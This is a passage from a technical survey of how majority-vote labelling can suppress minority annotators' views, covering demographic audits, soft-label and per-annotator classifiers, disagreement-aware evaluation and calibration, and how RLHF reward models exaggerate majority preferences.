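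The degrees of freedom in the test for racial differences imply about 2,390 annotators, but the study lists only 1,481 for this dataset. If the test counted some people more than once, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

Finally, the audit can't show what caused the gap. Black annotators may have read the texts differently as a group, labelled them less consistently, or received harder texts. Only the first would mean that the majority vote had overruled a shared view.

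### Shared views and scattered disagreement

*GRASP* offers a way to separate a shared view from inconsistent labelling. For each group, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues measured how much its members agreed with each other and how much they agreed with everyone else, then divided the first figure by the second:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside it

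If a group's labels are merely inconsistent, its members agree with each other as little as they agree with outsiders, and the index is close to 1. An index well above 1 means members share a standard that outsiders don't.

The researchers applied this to the safety ratings in DICES, leaving out the 19 low-quality raters. The other 104 all judged the same conversations, so differences in the items can't explain differences between the groups. Neither age nor gender made a significant difference by itself. Among the racial groups, only Latine raters (a gender-neutral term for Latinos and Latinas) had an index significantly above 1. The differences were larger when the researchers combined race with gender. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha and a related measure for pairs from different groups.

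| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly 3 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 in the whole dataset, so they seem to share a more lenient standard. Asian women agreed with people outside their group more than with each other, so there is no sign of a common standard that a majority vote could suppress. An audit by race alone would have missed the difference between White men and White women, because the two groups' labels partly cancel out when combined.

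The groups are small, and only the index for White men remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Agreement is also low throughout the table. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues suspect that their measure overcorrects for how common the "safe" label is, since other measures gave much higher figures. But even in the most cohesive groups, members disagreed with each other nearly as much as with outsiders.

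Different traits mattered when the researchers analysed D3, a different task in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. The index was significantly above 1 for sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22), but close to 1 for the Indian cultural sphere and the "Sinosphere", the region under Chinese cultural influence. Age made a significant difference in D3, although it had not in DICES.

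The index doesn't show whether a group wins or loses the vote, which limits its use in an audit. A cohesive group that makes up most of the pool would have a high index and win almost every vote.

### What the DICES majority overlooked

Oesterling and colleagues used the rules they had fitted to the ratings to compare groups with the majority label. They looked for conversations that the majority called safe and a group called unsafe, then checked how many the group's own rules could predict. Most groups had rules that identified such conversations. A model trained on the majority's labels wouldn't learn that these groups consider those conversations harmful.

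The rules predicted fewer of the disagreements for Gen Z raters, people with a college degree, women and White raters. Oesterling and colleagues point out that these were the majority groups in their categories, so these groups' rules were already closer to the majority's. This is consistent with majority voting, since larger groups cast more of the votes.

This result seems to conflict with *GRASP*, where White raters were the racial group that agreed least with other raters, at 0.159. One possible reason is that Oesterling and colleagues counted disagreement only when a group called a conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. White men disagreed with others partly by being more lenient, and their measure excludes that kind of disagreement.

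Their proposed remedy is similarly one-sided. They suggest adding each underrepresented group's rules to the majority's and flagging a conversation if any group's rules would flag it. This protects groups who see more harm than the majority does, but gives no weight to groups who see less.

### Asking people outside the pool

An audit can also recruit new people and compare their answers with a finished dataset's labels. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) did this in *NLPositionality* with volunteers on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves. The volunteers judged whether 300 everyday actions from the Social Chemistry dataset were acceptable and whether 300 statements from the DynaHate dataset were hate speech. 1,096 people from 87 countries gave 16,299 answers.

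The volunteers hadn't produced the original labels, so their own votes couldn't inflate the results. But how well the dataset matches different people's views also depends on its instructions and choice of annotators, so the study can't show how much of any mismatch comes from aggregation.

Santy and colleagues averaged each demographic group's answers for each item, then calculated how strongly these averages correlated with the dataset's labels, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no match. For the acceptability of actions, the correlation was 0.76 for people living in English-speaking countries and 0.49 for people in African and Islamic countries. For hate speech, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.35. On the same two tasks, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.69 for White volunteers, and 0.61 and 0.56 for Black volunteers.

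These comparisons have a weakness that is easy to overlook. An average of ten people's answers contains less random noise than an average of two, so it correlates better with almost anything. White volunteers gave 3,102 answers about the 300 actions, or about ten per action. Black volunteers gave 465, or roughly two for each action that had any. If one person's answers correlate with the dataset's labels at r₁, and any two people's answers correlate with each other at ρ, the average of n people correlates with the labels at

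rₙ = r₁ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Suppose that r₁ is 0.56 for volunteers of every race and that ρ is 0.55, about the level of agreement the study reports among White volunteers. The average of ten people would then have a correlation of 0.73, and the average of two people 0.64. The difference in the number of volunteers alone could therefore produce about three-quarters of the racial gap on this task. A similar calculation for hate speech accounts for nearly all of the gap there.

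The same adjustment barely changes the gap between native and non-native English speakers, because both groups were large. On the first task, it would lower the correlation for native speakers from 0.76 to about 0.73, which is still above the 0.62 the study found for non-native speakers. *NLPositionality* is therefore good evidence that these datasets fit native speakers better, but much weaker evidence that they fit White people better.

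A group that gave few answers can also appear better represented than it is. Answers from people living in West and South Asia correlated more strongly with the hate-speech labels than answers from people in English-speaking countries (0.77 against 0.72), but the West and South Asia figure is based on only 21 answers.

### Is the consensus Western, White and male?

The 2026 review *The Consensus Trap* claims that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White and male perspective. It cites two studies for this, *NLPositionality* and *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022).

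Gordon and colleagues used a dataset in which 17,280 people in the United States had rated the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 4. They trained an ordinary model that makes one prediction per comment, then measured how far its predictions were from individual annotators' ratings. The average error was 1.12 points for Black annotators, 0.87 for White annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. It was also lower for women than for men.

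The table compares these results with those of the other audits. A higher number means a closer match, except in the row for Gordon and colleagues.

| Study and measure | Western? | White? | Male? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santy and colleagues, acceptable actions (correlation) | English-speaking countries 0.76, African and Islamic countries 0.49 | White 0.73, Black 0.61 | Men 0.73, women 0.74 |
| Santy and colleagues, hate speech (correlation) | English-speaking countries 0.72, African and Islamic countries 0.35 | White 0.69, Black 0.56 | Men 0.65, women 0.63 |
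| Gordon and colleagues, toxicity (average error, lower is closer) | US annotators only | White 0.87, Black 1.12, Asian 0.83 | Men 0.94, women 0.86 |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues, sentiment (kappa) | Not compared | White 0.42, Black 0.37 | No significant difference |
| *GRASP*, chatbot safety (agreement with others) | US raters only | White 0.159, the lowest of five groups | No significant difference |

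The evidence for "Western" is reasonably good, although it comes from two English-language datasets. The evidence for "White" is mixed. Black annotators match the combined labels less well than White annotators in several studies, but Asian annotators had the closest match in *Jury Learning*, and White raters had the lowest agreement with others in DICES. There is almost no evidence for "male". The two studies the review cites found either no real difference or a closer match for women.

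Correlation ignores uniform shifts, so it could miss some differences between men and women. If women rated every action one point less acceptable than men did, both groups would have the same correlation with the labels. But the average error in *Jury Learning* would reflect such a shift, and by that measure the model was closer to women.

Combined labels tend to match the views of whoever did most of the labelling, which is a better summary than the review's phrase. Santy and colleagues report that the annotators of both their datasets were mostly White women, from the United States for one and Britain for the other. For a new dataset, an audit is therefore more reliable than the review's phrase.

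### Why demographics say little about individuals

In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson showed that US states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less likely to be literate. Immigrants tended to settle in states where more people could read. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is now called the ecological fallacy.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much demographic information helps a model to predict individual annotators' labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people, drawn from the same dataset as *Jury Learning*, and compared three models:

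- The first learned each annotator's habits from that person's other labels.
- The second also had a component for each demographic group, such as an age range or a level of education.
- The third had the same components, but the researchers had assigned the annotators to groups at random.

Real demographic information did not significantly improve the models' scores, and random groups worked as well as real ones. On a 0-to-100 measure of accuracy, the models scored 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 for men and 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 for women.

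Biester and colleagues (2022), cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, similarly found no significant differences between annotators of different genders on four language tasks. These are the less socially charged tasks that Xu and Jurgens mention, so the result may not apply to insults or threats.

*Jury Learning* is compatible with this result, even though demographic information reduced its model's average error from 0.90 to 0.81, because that model began with no information about the annotator. When Gordon and colleagues added each person's own labels as well, the error fell to 0.61. Demographics are thus a weak clue to how someone will label, and they add little once we have the same person's labels for other items.

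A group's average can still differ from that of the rest of the pool even when its members differ far more from one another, as they do in DICES. A dataset maker can therefore use demographics to check whether a pool is lopsided, but shouldn't assume that one Black annotator or one woman can represent everyone else in that group.

### Small average gaps and large gaps on a few items

Most items in a dataset have nothing to do with any particular group, so averaging over all of them can make a large disagreement look small. If only five in every 100 comments are jokes about nationalities, a group that shares E's standard still matches the majority on 95% of comments, even though the majority overrules it on every joke. An audit of the whole dataset would show a gap of only five percentage points.

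There is some evidence that this happens with attacks on annotators' own groups. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and colleagues (2022), in which LGBTQ annotators tended to find homophobic content more toxic than others did. *The Consensus Trap* cites another study, in which annotators were significantly more likely to mark hate speech when it targeted their own race. Orlikowski and colleagues' own data covered toxicity in general, and they expect demographic information to help more on comments about the annotators' groups.

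In *NLPositionality*, men's and women's ratings had almost the same overall correlation with the labels for how acceptable actions are. But for "telling a woman what to do", men's average rating was −0.38, which the researchers class as "it's okay", and women's was −1.33, classed as "it's bad". This only illustrates how similar correlations can hide a disagreement, because the researchers picked the example to show disagreement, and among 300 actions a few will show large gaps by chance.

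Gaps can also depend on the label. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people sorted social media posts about US elections into categories of harmful content. Their political ideology was clearly associated with the label "speculation", at a strength of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only 0.06 for "conspiracy". Annotators further to the right were also somewhat more likely to mark posts as hate speech. The study's tests treat every label as independent, so they probably overstate how certain these results are. Still, an average across all the labels would hide most of the difference on "speculation".

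An audit should therefore repeat the comparison on the items where a group has the most at stake, such as comments that mention it. The dataset maker needs to choose those items before looking at the results, or they will just be picking out the largest chance differences. There may be few such items, and few annotators from the group may have labelled them, so a non-significant result often means only that the audit was too small. Fleisig and colleagues later built a model around the views of the group that a comment targets.

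### When nobody recorded who the annotators were

For many datasets, outsiders can't run this audit. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half (78) report nothing about their annotators' demographics. Of the rest, 33 report age and 33 report gender, but only six report sexual orientation. Only three report political leanings, so someone who suspects that annotators' politics affected the labels could check only those three.

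Nine of the datasets in the survey exclude items on which annotators disagreed, so an audit of the remaining items would find excellent agreement in every group.

Researchers often leave small groups out of the analysis even when the information exists. Prabhakaran and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 50 annotators from their 2021 audit. This was sensible statistically, but it means the audit provides no evidence about the groups most likely to be outvoted.

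If a dataset has annotator-level labels but no demographics, its makers could instead group annotators by how they label, as Ivey and colleagues suggested. Belay and colleagues measure how often each pair of annotators agrees, then use a clustering algorithm to group those who label similarly. In one dataset of Nigerian Pidgin posts, this divided eleven annotators into clusters of three, three and five. A dataset maker could then check which clusters are usually outvoted.

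However, Belay and colleagues set the number of clusters in advance, based on the smallest number of annotators for any item. The algorithm will therefore produce three clusters from a dataset with three labels per item, whether the annotators hold three different views or only one. To find out whether a cluster reflects a real difference, the dataset maker can form the clusters from half of the items and check whether each cluster's members still agree with each other on the rest.

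## Training and testing models when annotators disagree

An audit examines labels that people have already given, but a classifier trained on those labels can apply the majority's judgments to millions of comments that no annotator has seen.

### What a classifier learns from a two-to-one vote

A classifier for offensive comments gives each comment a probability p of being offensive. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty, usually cross-entropy, which for two labels is

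penalty = −t × ln(p) − (1 − t) × ln(1 − p)

The target t comes from the annotators. Suppose two out of three call a joke offensive. A majority vote turns their answers into a hard label, a single label with no record of doubt. The target is then 1, so the penalty keeps falling as p rises to 1. A classifier that outputs 0.67, the share of annotators who objected, incurs a penalty of 0.41. With a soft label, the target is 0.67, and the penalty is lowest when p is also 0.67.

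A hard label therefore pushes the classifier to be as certain about this joke as about a death threat that all three annotators marked. The effect is usually weaker in practice, because the classifier learns from many similar jokes, and some of them will have the opposite majority label. Cheng and colleagues found that the classifier still ends up overconfident, and that voting also loses efficiency. But when the same people label everything, as A to E did, similar jokes always get the same majority label, and the classifier learns to be almost certain.

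Having different annotators label different items can also make the combined labels contradict each other. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two posts that contain the same phrase but go to different people. Most of the first group find the phrase hateful and most of the second group don't, so majority voting gives the posts opposite labels. The classifier then has to learn from contradictory labels, even though every annotator may have been consistent.

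### Why a test on majority labels hides the loss

Developers test a classifier on items they left out of training. If a majority vote produced the test labels too, learning E's standard can only lower the classifier's score. On the ten comments, a classifier that copied the majority would score 100% while contradicting E on every joke, and one that reproduced E's labels exactly would score 60%.

*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit that six annotators labelled for hate speech. Three of the annotators were Muslim immigrants in the UK and three were not. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the immigrants labelled the tweet as hateful and the others didn't. These votes are three-to-three ties, and the dataset's hard labels for ties are chosen at random. For these tweets, testing a classifier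 against the hard labels therefore measures how often it matches a random choice.

### Soft labels and separate outputs

Soft labels, the simplest alternative, record how many annotators dissented but not which ones, so they lose the pattern in E's labels. NUTMEG estimates a separate truth for each group, so its labels keep more of this pattern, but only for groups the dataset maker has defined.

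Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built a classifier with a separate output for each annotator. The outputs share the language model BERT, which turns a text into a list of numbers. A small layer for each annotator then turns those numbers into that person's predicted label. Each annotator's labels train both that person's layer and the shared model, so predictions for people who labelled few items still benefit from everyone else's labels. For a new text, the classifier predicts every annotator's label, and the developer decides how to combine the predictions.

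The researchers tried this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. They combined the predictions by majority vote and scored the results against the annotators' majority labels. The separate outputs reached an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority labels. (F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that balances missed hate speech against false alarms.) Even on this measure, voting after training worked slightly better than voting before it, and training took only about two minutes longer.

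Separate outputs did better on two of six emotions and worse on four, including a loss of four points on "fear". When the researchers kept only annotators with more than 1,000 labels, separate outputs did better on four of the six, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The benefit was clearer for estimating disagreement. In all but one comparison, the spread among the predicted labels matched real disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did.

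Many datasets have far fewer labels per person. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, tested a separate output for each worker on offensive tweets labelled by more than 800 crowdworkers. The separate outputs predicted individual workers' labels with an F1 of 61.9, compared with 66.8 for a classifier trained on majority labels. For workers who had labelled few tweets, the separate outputs had too little training data to predict as well as the majority classifier.

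Mokhberian and colleagues instead learned a list of numbers for each annotator, added it to the numbers for the text, and used a single output for everyone. This raised F1 to 69.7 and also beat both other methods on irony and toxicity datasets, though by only about one point on irony.

### Choosing whose judgment counts

A developer whose model predicts every annotator's label still has to decide whose label to act on. If the developer takes a majority vote of the predictions, E is outvoted again, after training instead of before it.

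In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, the person running the system chooses a panel. For comments that attack women or Black people, they might ask for a certain number of jurors from those groups. The system predicts how annotators with those characteristics would rate the comment, then reports the spread of ratings and an overall verdict. Suppose one annotator in five shares E's standard. A jury of twelve in the same proportions would include two or three of them and let the jokes through, while a jury with seven would flag them. Whoever chooses the jury's composition can be asked to defend it, whereas the composition of an ordinary majority vote depends on who signed up for the work.

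Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that the person choosing may not recognise whom a comment targets, or may pick jurors who confirm their own opinion. They therefore made the choice automatic, on the principle that members of the targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a comment harms them. Their system works in three steps:

1. One model reads a comment and names the group or groups it targets.
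2. Another reads the comment together with a short description of an annotator, covering demographics and experience of online content, and predicts that person's rating from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (very offensive).
3. The system then predicts the ratings of annotators who belong to the targeted group.

The table compares the system with a baseline that has no information about annotators. All the figures are average errors for members of the targeted group.

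| Prediction | Baseline | With annotator information |
|---|---|---|
| Group's average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Individual members' ratings | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Ratings when the group found the comment at least somewhat offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Variance among members | 1.69 | 1.22 |

The improvement in the first three rows is about a sixth of a point. On comments that the group did find offensive, which matter most here, the predictions are still off by most of a step on the scale. In a check of 100 comments, the first model named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least some of the right groups for 81%.

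The system may not have learned about groups at all. Fewer than 9% of the descriptions fitted more than one annotator, so it may partly have recognised individuals. Across all annotators, a model given only the comment had an error of 0.88, and adding a single trait never brought this below 0.87. Orlikowski and colleagues, using the same ratings, similarly found that demographics add little to predictions about individuals. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using the predictions to flag comments for human review or to decide whose opinion to seek, but warn against using them in place of a more diverse pool of annotators.

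### The hateful and the merely offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) appears to show that none of this helps. The study used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. Annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. In 405 of these (42.6%), which the researchers call boundary cases, every label was either "hateful" or "offensive".

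They read this as a sign that annotators set different thresholds for hate. But the other 57.4% of disputed posts had at least one "normal" label, so most disputes were partly about whether the post was harmful at all. The study's significance test concerns a different result from the 42.6%, namely that annotators disagreed more often on posts with the majority label "offensive" (67.9%) than on hateful (50.5%) or normal ones (35.5%). We would expect this of the middle category on a three-point scale, since people can err or differ in both directions.

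The words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence. For each pair of annotators who chose different labels on a boundary case, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. The result was above one half for 58.2% of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Annotators who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those who chose the same label. Random clicking can't easily explain this. But an annotator who looked only for slurs would also highlight the obvious words, so the overlap doesn't show that everyone considered the whole post.

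Muhumuza and colleagues then trained BERT on HateXplain in three ways.

| Result | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on boundary cases | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

They conclude that the damage happens before training and that dataset makers should collect labels differently, for example by asking annotators to rate harm from 1 to 5. They suspect that reward models, which score chatbots' answers, have the same problem, but they didn't test any.

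The accuracy figures can't support this conclusion, because on disputed posts they measure agreement with the majority label. A model that had learned the dissenter's view perfectly would be marked wrong every time. Even a perfect model of the whole pool would do badly. Suppose 60% of the pool would call a post hateful and 40% offensive. When three random annotators split two to one on it, the majority label is "hateful" only 60% of the time. The model would correctly predict "hateful" as the pool's preference and still score 60%, close to what all three methods achieved.

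The method with separate outputs was also at a disadvantage because the researchers averaged the outputs for 106 annotators to get one answer per post. This combined the views that the model had been trained to keep apart, and the researchers acknowledge that it can hide minority predictions. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had also compared each output with the labels of the annotator it represented, and we would need a similar test to find out whether this model preserved minority views. On disputed posts with the majority label "offensive", the averaged model's accuracy was 24.5%, compared with 45.4% for the model trained on majority labels, and averaging may not fully explain the difference.

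The drop in confidence is useful because a moderator is more likely to check an answer with a confidence of 0.495 than one with 0.710. But averaging outputs that disagree automatically lowers confidence, and the study reports confidence only for wrong answers, so the model may have become less confident in its right answers too.

In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) found on three datasets that a model trained on majority labels gave those labels a lower probability when annotators had disagreed, although it had never seen the individual votes. On items where this probability was below one half, a model trained on each annotator's labels was more confident about minority labels than about majority ones.

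Minority labels can therefore contain a pattern that a model can learn. But the way the items were chosen makes this result more likely. If a model assigns the majority label a low probability, the text probably resembles others with a different label, and in some cases the majority may be wrong.

### Contested comments in three Arabic dialects

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, November 2026) allows a fairer comparison because it also scores the models against the annotators' votes. It presents MuDAS, a set of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. All three agreed on 65.9% of the comments, and the researchers call the other 34.1% contested.

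Carelessness probably does not explain most of the splits. The annotators got at least 95% of the hidden test questions right, and when they saw 96 comments a second time, they gave the same label 93.4% of the time on average. Yet one Moroccan annotator marked about a third of comments as sexist, while the other two marked more than half.

Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic versions of BERT on hard labels, soft labels and separate outputs. Measured against the majority label, the three methods did about equally well. To measure the match with the actual votes, they used the Manhattan distance, which for two labels is

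distance = 2 × |share of annotators who said "sexist" − share the model predicts|

On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2 (the worst possible), the average distance was 0.508 for hard labels, 0.486 for soft labels and 0.470 for separate outputs. But most of the individual differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the votes on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. This is probably because soft labels make a model's predictions less extreme on all comments. Suppose a model's predicted probability of "sexist" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Its distance from the votes falls from 0.57 to 0.37 if two of three annotators said "sexist", but rises from 0.10 to 0.30 if all three did.

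A moderation team might still accept that drawback if the model could pick out contested comments for human review, but none of the methods did this reliably. Bazaid and Zubiaga ranked comments by how close each model's prediction was to an even split. The best model ranked a random contested comment above a random unanimous one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for a simple model that only counts words. The task is hard partly because a single vote can make a comment contested. If the annotators were equally likely to change their minds on every comment, nearly one in five unanimous comments would become contested on a second labelling.

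MuDAS also shows that similar scores against majority labels can hide very different mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, scored 0.80 on the combined test set (on a version of F1 that runs from 0 to 1), and the better of the two BERT models scored 0.77. The BERT models missed sexism without open insults, such as claims that a wife's duty is obedience. GPT-5.6 Terra more often flagged comments that most annotators had accepted, including religious advice about modest dress. On the Moroccan comments, it agreed with the two stricter annotators 83 to 85% of the time and with the more lenient one 73% of the time. The BERT models agreed with all three about equally.

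### Scoring against everyone's labels

Several competitions now score systems against the annotators' votes instead of the winning label, which can change who wins. In the 2023 round of EXIST, a series of contests on detecting sexism, six people of varied gender and age labelled each tweet. *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (2023), which describes one team's entry, sets out three kinds of score: single answers against single labels, probabilities against the share of annotators who chose each label, and single answers against those shares.

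Bazaid and Zubiaga report that when the organisers scored systems against the share of annotators who chose each label, the best system that gave probabilities scored 64.2 and the best that gave only single answers scored 57.3. A single answer counts as a probability of 100%, so it can't match a four-to-two vote. The team that came first on single labels came only 14th to 16th on shares. The series still uses this kind of scoring, according to *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026), an entry in this year's round.

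Rankings changed less in the 2023 round of Learning With Disagreements, a series of contests that covers several subjective tasks. Leonardelli and colleagues, who ran it, found that cross-entropy and F1 ranked the systems fairly similarly. One team that had ignored disagreement in training ranked six places lower by cross-entropy than by F1. Almost all the other teams had trained on the individual or soft labels, which may be why the order changed so little. The organisers also found that the best 14 systems got the majority label wrong on 46% of the items that divided annotators most evenly, so the F1 ranking on these items depended largely on luck.

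Cross-entropy penalizes even a perfect system when annotators disagree. If one annotator in five objects to a joke, a system that correctly answers 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.50, while a perfect answer on a unanimous comment gets zero. Datasets with more disagreement therefore look harder, and we can't compare scores between datasets with different amounts of it.

The latest round, in 2025, dropped F1 and scored systems entirely on how well they captured the annotators' varied answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes one task of predicting the share of annotators who chose each label and another of predicting each annotator's answer. For the first task, the organisers used the Manhattan distance on yes-or-no questions. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains that they used the Wasserstein distance on rating scales, which penalises a prediction more the further it is from the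 real ratings, so mistaking a 5 for a 4 counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for a 1.

A system that predicts one objection to every joke gets a perfect score on the first task even if it attributes the objections to A, so only the second task would show whether a system had learned E's standard.

Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave large language models examples of how an annotator had labelled other items and asked them to predict that person's label for a new one. They report that this worked well, and that combining the predictions for all annotators gave competitive soft labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga had less success when they gave GPT-5.6 Terra eight examples per annotator. Compared with only asking whether a comment was sexist, adding the examples reduced errors in predicting individual annotators' labels for the Saudi and Egyptian comments, but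 raised the error rate from 20.6% to 23.7% for the Moroccan ones, where the annotators differed most. Eight examples may be too few to convey a person's standard.

### When 80% confidence should mean 80%

A well-calibrated classifier is correct on 80% of the comments it labels with 80% confidence. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An answer normally counts as correct if it matches the majority label, which causes problems when annotators disagree.

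*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual measure of calibration can penalize a classifier for accurately reflecting human disagreement. It uses ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one statement follows from another, and considers a hypothetical classifier whose confidence in each label equals the share of people who chose it. If 60 people chose a label, the classifier picks that label with 60% confidence. Its choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, and the usual measure treats the gap between confidence and accuracy as error. Its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. To improve this score, the classifier would have to overstate how much people agree.

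After training a classifier, developers often correct its confidence with temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the classifier less confident. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing T from majority labels can make calibration worse. In its synthetic dataset, annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of items. The correction appeared to work when measured against majority labels, with calibration error falling from 3.25% to 1.11%. But against labels drawn from the annotators' actual split, the error rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

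They then chose T in four ways for two real datasets, photographs with about 51 labels each and ChaosNLI. The table gives the error that remained, measured against the annotators' split, for one model on each dataset.

| Labels used to choose T | Photographs | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| All annotators' labels | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| One random annotator's label per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |
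| Majority label, with some probability moved to the other labels | 1.57% | 4.16% |

One randomly chosen label per item worked as well as the full set of labels for correcting a model's confidence, because over thousands of items each view appears in about the right proportion. A dataset maker who can afford only one label per item can therefore still make this correction, and one who has many labels does better to pick one at random than to take the majority.

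The method in the last row used no information about who disagreed or on which items. It assumed some doubt about every label, based on the model's own average confidence, and this removed most of the error on both datasets. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify which items people dispute. Similarly, soft labels in MuDAS improved the match on contested comments without identifying which comments were contested.

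Tao and colleagues also report improvements on images of skin disease, but they simulated the disagreement. They generated nine labels per image from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another, so every image of a given disease had the same chance of each mistake. Real dermatologists presumably disagree more about some images than others.

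## Pooling people's preferences to train chat models

A chat model writes text instead of classifying what people have written. Most requests have no single correct answer, so developers ask annotators which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any answer. They then train the chat model to write answers that score highly.

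### From comparisons to scores

The usual reward model relies on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two answers' scores, and the probability of choosing one over the other depends only on the gap between them. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If the gap is 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

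The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer one score for everybody, so it treats any difference between two people's choices as chance. That makes it a noise model, and in one respect a cruder one than Dawid and Skene's, because it has no term for the annotator, while theirs estimates separate error rates for each annotator.

Suppose 70% of people choose answer A over answer B. The best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, whether everyone leans mildly towards A and would choose it seven times in ten, or 70% always choose A and 30% firmly reject it, perhaps because it contains a joke like the ones E objected to. Hardly anyone minds which answer they get in the first case, but in the second, 30% of people object every time the chat model gives A.

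So far, the reward model has at least kept the 70–30 split, as a soft label would. Most of the split disappears in the next step. When developers train the chat model on the scores, they usually add a penalty for departing from the model they started with, which discourages strange text that happens to score well. If the strength of the penalty is β, the best the chat model can do is

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score / β)

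If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained model prefers A by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

| People who choose A | Score gap | Odds of A over B, penalty 0.1 | Odds of A over B, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | about 1 million to 1 | 4 to 1 |

A penalty of 1 would reproduce the annotators' split exactly. Real training often stops before reaching the optimum, so the odds in the third column are extremes. Even so, a weak penalty always exaggerates the majority's preference.

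*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. With a penalty of 0.1, the caveats would appear in fewer than 2% of answers. A pooled reward model can't distinguish an even split between people with firm views from a pool of people who don't care. Gârbacea argues that it can't distinguish full agreement from an even split either, but this isn't quite right, because full agreement produces a large gap in reward and an even split produces none.

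Some developers skip the reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model directly on the comparisons. DPO uses the same formula, so it pools people's preferences in the same way.

### When only one person sees each comparison

Many preference datasets record no disagreement because only one person judged each item. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for datasets for comparing groups of annotators and had to reject two well-known ones. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores without identifying the annotators.

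MultiPref was suitable because two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them, although in some of those cases one expert chose a winner and the other called a tie. If only one expert had judged each comparison, these disagreements would be missing from the data.

Data with only one judgment per comparison still records some dissent. As with the single random labels that Tao and colleagues used, dissenters' choices appear across many similar items, so a reward model can learn that people split 70 to 30 on a certain kind of answer. But nobody can tell which comparisons people would have disagreed about or, without annotator identifiers, whether the 30% are the same people each time.

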